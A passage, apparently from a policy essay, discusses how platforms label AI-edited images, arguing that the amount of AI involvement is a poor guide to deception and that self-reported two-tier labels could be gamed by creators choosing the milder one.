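The amount of AI involvement is therefore an unreliable guide to deception, even when everyone reports it honestly. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* objects to binary labels on similar grounds. Grades can also depend on what was edited. LeeYouk and Karahalios note that Adobe Stock treats changes to the main subject differently from some background extensions and object removals. That rule would separate the woman's tears from the litter bin, but it could put a witness in the background in the same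 category as the bin.

Two labels are probably still better than one if a platform can verify most labels and keeps both kinds visible. But if the platform relies mainly on creators' own descriptions, people who want to deceive viewers could quickly start choosing the milder label.
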